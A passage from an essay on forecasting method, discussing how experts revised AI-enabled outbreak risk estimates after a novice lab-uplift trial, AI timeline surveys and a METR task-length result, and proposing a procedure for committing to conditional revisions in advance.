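Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 did not change them.

It makes sense that the forecasters lowered their estimates, because AI had helped much less than most of them expected. The small size of the change is also defensible, because the outcome included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what novices can achieve with AI, and a trial of 2025 models is limited evidence about 2028. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial started with a lower median estimate, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10%. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's answers as well as the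 results, so some of that agreement may be conformity.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got stronger results. The median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without it. The estimate was 1.3% if half of the people with AI succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did.

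These answers are hard to reconcile with the forecasters' earlier ones. Before the trial, they had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, yet they had put the risk at 0.3%, not 0.7%. They had also expected 12% of the other group to succeed, so they thought AI helped less than it did in the imagined trial, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. People may raise a risk estimate more when asked to assume an alarming result than when they already expect it. That would also help to explain the 1.5%. But in Aina and colleagues' experiment with coloured balls, people who imagined the evidence changed their estimates too little, so the error may depend on whether people are given the relevant numbers or have to judge for themselves how alarming the news is.

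The promised figures are also hard to reconcile with 0.2%. Today's estimate should be an average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, and no average of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3% can be as low as 0.2%. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because a repeat with almost no successes might lower the estimate further, and the published medians come partly from different sets of respondents.

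Someone can also commit to a revision by building a model. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group would cause an epidemic. If a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judged that AI could also help plan an attack, Righetti's estimate would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. The median estimate among eleven reviewers would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

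Righetti's sevenfold increase looks much more alarming than the survey's rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, mostly because it began from a lower starting estimate. Righetti considered only lone attackers, whereas the survey covered every kind of human-caused outbreak. The conditions also differ. In absolute terms, the survey's increase was 0.4 percentage points, the reviewers' was 0.5 and Righetti's was 0.85. Anyone comparing promised revisions should look at the absolute increases as well as the ratios.

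### Evidence since the trial

Active Site plans to repeat the trial. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the first one as a snapshot of mid-2025. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relies on the original trial for evidence about laboratory work. It also cites a study of biological problems that can be solved at a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

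The trial result may also reflect wrong advice from the models, although some people first took it as proof that laboratory work requires skills that nobody can learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers found that the models had often made mistakes, including on work that needed no manual skill, and that models from 2026 no longer made several of them.

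A forecaster who lowered the risk estimate because they thought manual skill was a lasting barrier should therefore raise it partway back. One who lowered it only because mid-2025 models were not good enough has less to undo, but should expect the evidence to go out of date quickly. Both might have written down 0.2%, so a reader could not tell from the number alone which of them needs to change it.

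One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), gives another reason for caution, which is that a trial measures the model and the user together, and many people are slow to learn what a model can do. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped them find what was going wrong. The organiser also notes that four new leading models came out during the trial.

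### When AI progress came early

Forecasters have faced the same problem with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that the institute surveyed in April and May. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, on which level 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture.

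Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because each comparison covers the same people, a change of panel can't explain the rise. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the averages, with about 15% of the participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

The panel also said when it expected AGI, which the institute defined as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this by 2100 and, assuming it happens by then, a median date of 2050. A single forecaster who gave both answers would be implying a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Neither group had an earlier answer to this question, so the dates don't show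 how much anyone's forecast had changed.

The panel was asked to predict the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the progress the panel had expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

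Whether the experts should then have moved their AGI date forward from 2050 depends on what they would have said in April if asked to assume a three-hour result by May. An expert who thought such tests were weak evidence about most jobs could reasonably keep the date. But if nobody recorded the answer beforehand, it is easy to decide afterward that a surprise didn't matter.

Forecasters have often made similar misses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year. Alexander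 (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists this forecast among their failures.

A single event forecast at 5% proves little, and these misses are not independent, since one burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. But forecasters who expect to revise in the same direction again should make that revision now.

Faster progress need not lead every forecaster to expect AGI sooner. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the 2025 predictions in their detailed scenario AI 2027, which described superintelligence arriving during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for other changes. The evidence that led most forecasters to expect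 more from AI therefore gave Lifland and Kokotajlo a reason to expect AGI later.

### A procedure for revising

Before the milestone is reached, a forecaster should record the current risk, the chance of reaching the milestone by a stated date, and the risk if it is or isn't reached by then. The forecaster can then use the law of total probability to check whether these numbers are consistent. The forecaster should also record what else the conditional estimate assumes, such as which safeguards will exist and what else an AI that reaches the milestone will be able to do. The 1.5% figure would have been far more useful if each expert had recorded this information.

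When the date arrives, someone has to apply the milestone's stated test, such as whether a model matched the top team of virologists, even if passing it now seems unimpressive. Anyone who decides that the test was too easy should still record that the milestone occurred, and give the test's weakness as a reason for departing from the promised estimate. Otherwise forecasters can avoid almost any revision by redefining the milestone.

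The next step is to ask the same people for a new estimate and compare it with the one each of them said they would give if the milestone were reached, instead of comparing medians. Active Site and the institute came close to this by collecting forecasts before the trial's results and going back to most of the same people afterwards.

Any gap then needs a reason, preferably with a number attached. Suppose a forecaster promised 1.5% because there was an even chance that a model good enough to pass the virology test would also be a great help to novices in a laboratory. The forecaster put the risk at 2.5% if it was and 0.5% if it wasn't. A trial like Active Site's might lower the chance that such models are a great help from 50% to 10%, and the estimate would become:

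10% × 2.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 0.7%

A fall from 1.5% to 0.7% would then be a proper revision. An estimate of 0.3% would not be, because it is below even the 0.5% for models that give little help. To justify it, the forecaster would need another reason, such as new safeguards, or would have to admit that the original figures were too high. That admission would be a useful warning about the forecaster's other conditional estimates. The 77 forecasters could not have used the trial to justify their first answer of 0.3%, because they gave it before they knew the results.

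The institute thought AI had probably also met another of its 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. When several milestones occur, forecasters can't simply add the effects they predicted for each. For example, two milestones might each raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% alone. The risk after both might still be about 1.5% if they reveal the same ability, but it would be 2.7% if their effects were separate and additive. Forecasters therefore also have to estimate the risk for the combination in advance.

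A METR author recommends deciding in advance which trial results should trigger safeguards, and building those safeguards before they are urgently needed. A company that waits for the results will be under pressure to find reasons to dismiss them, just when its product is ready for release.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly estimate the chance of various disasters. In September 2026, their median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47%. Each model also predicted the best score that any AI would have on a broad index of abilities by 10 March 2027. When each model assumed a high score, which it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded, its risk estimate typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

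It is not yet clear how far to trust such estimates. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year earlier that AI models were much worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and experts still thought them worse than the best human forecasters. The dashboard will at least produce promises that people can check within months. But newer models may have replaced some of the four by March, and the new estimate would then come from a different panel, as happened in the 2025 surveys. The institute could avoid this by also giving the March news to the September models and asking them again.
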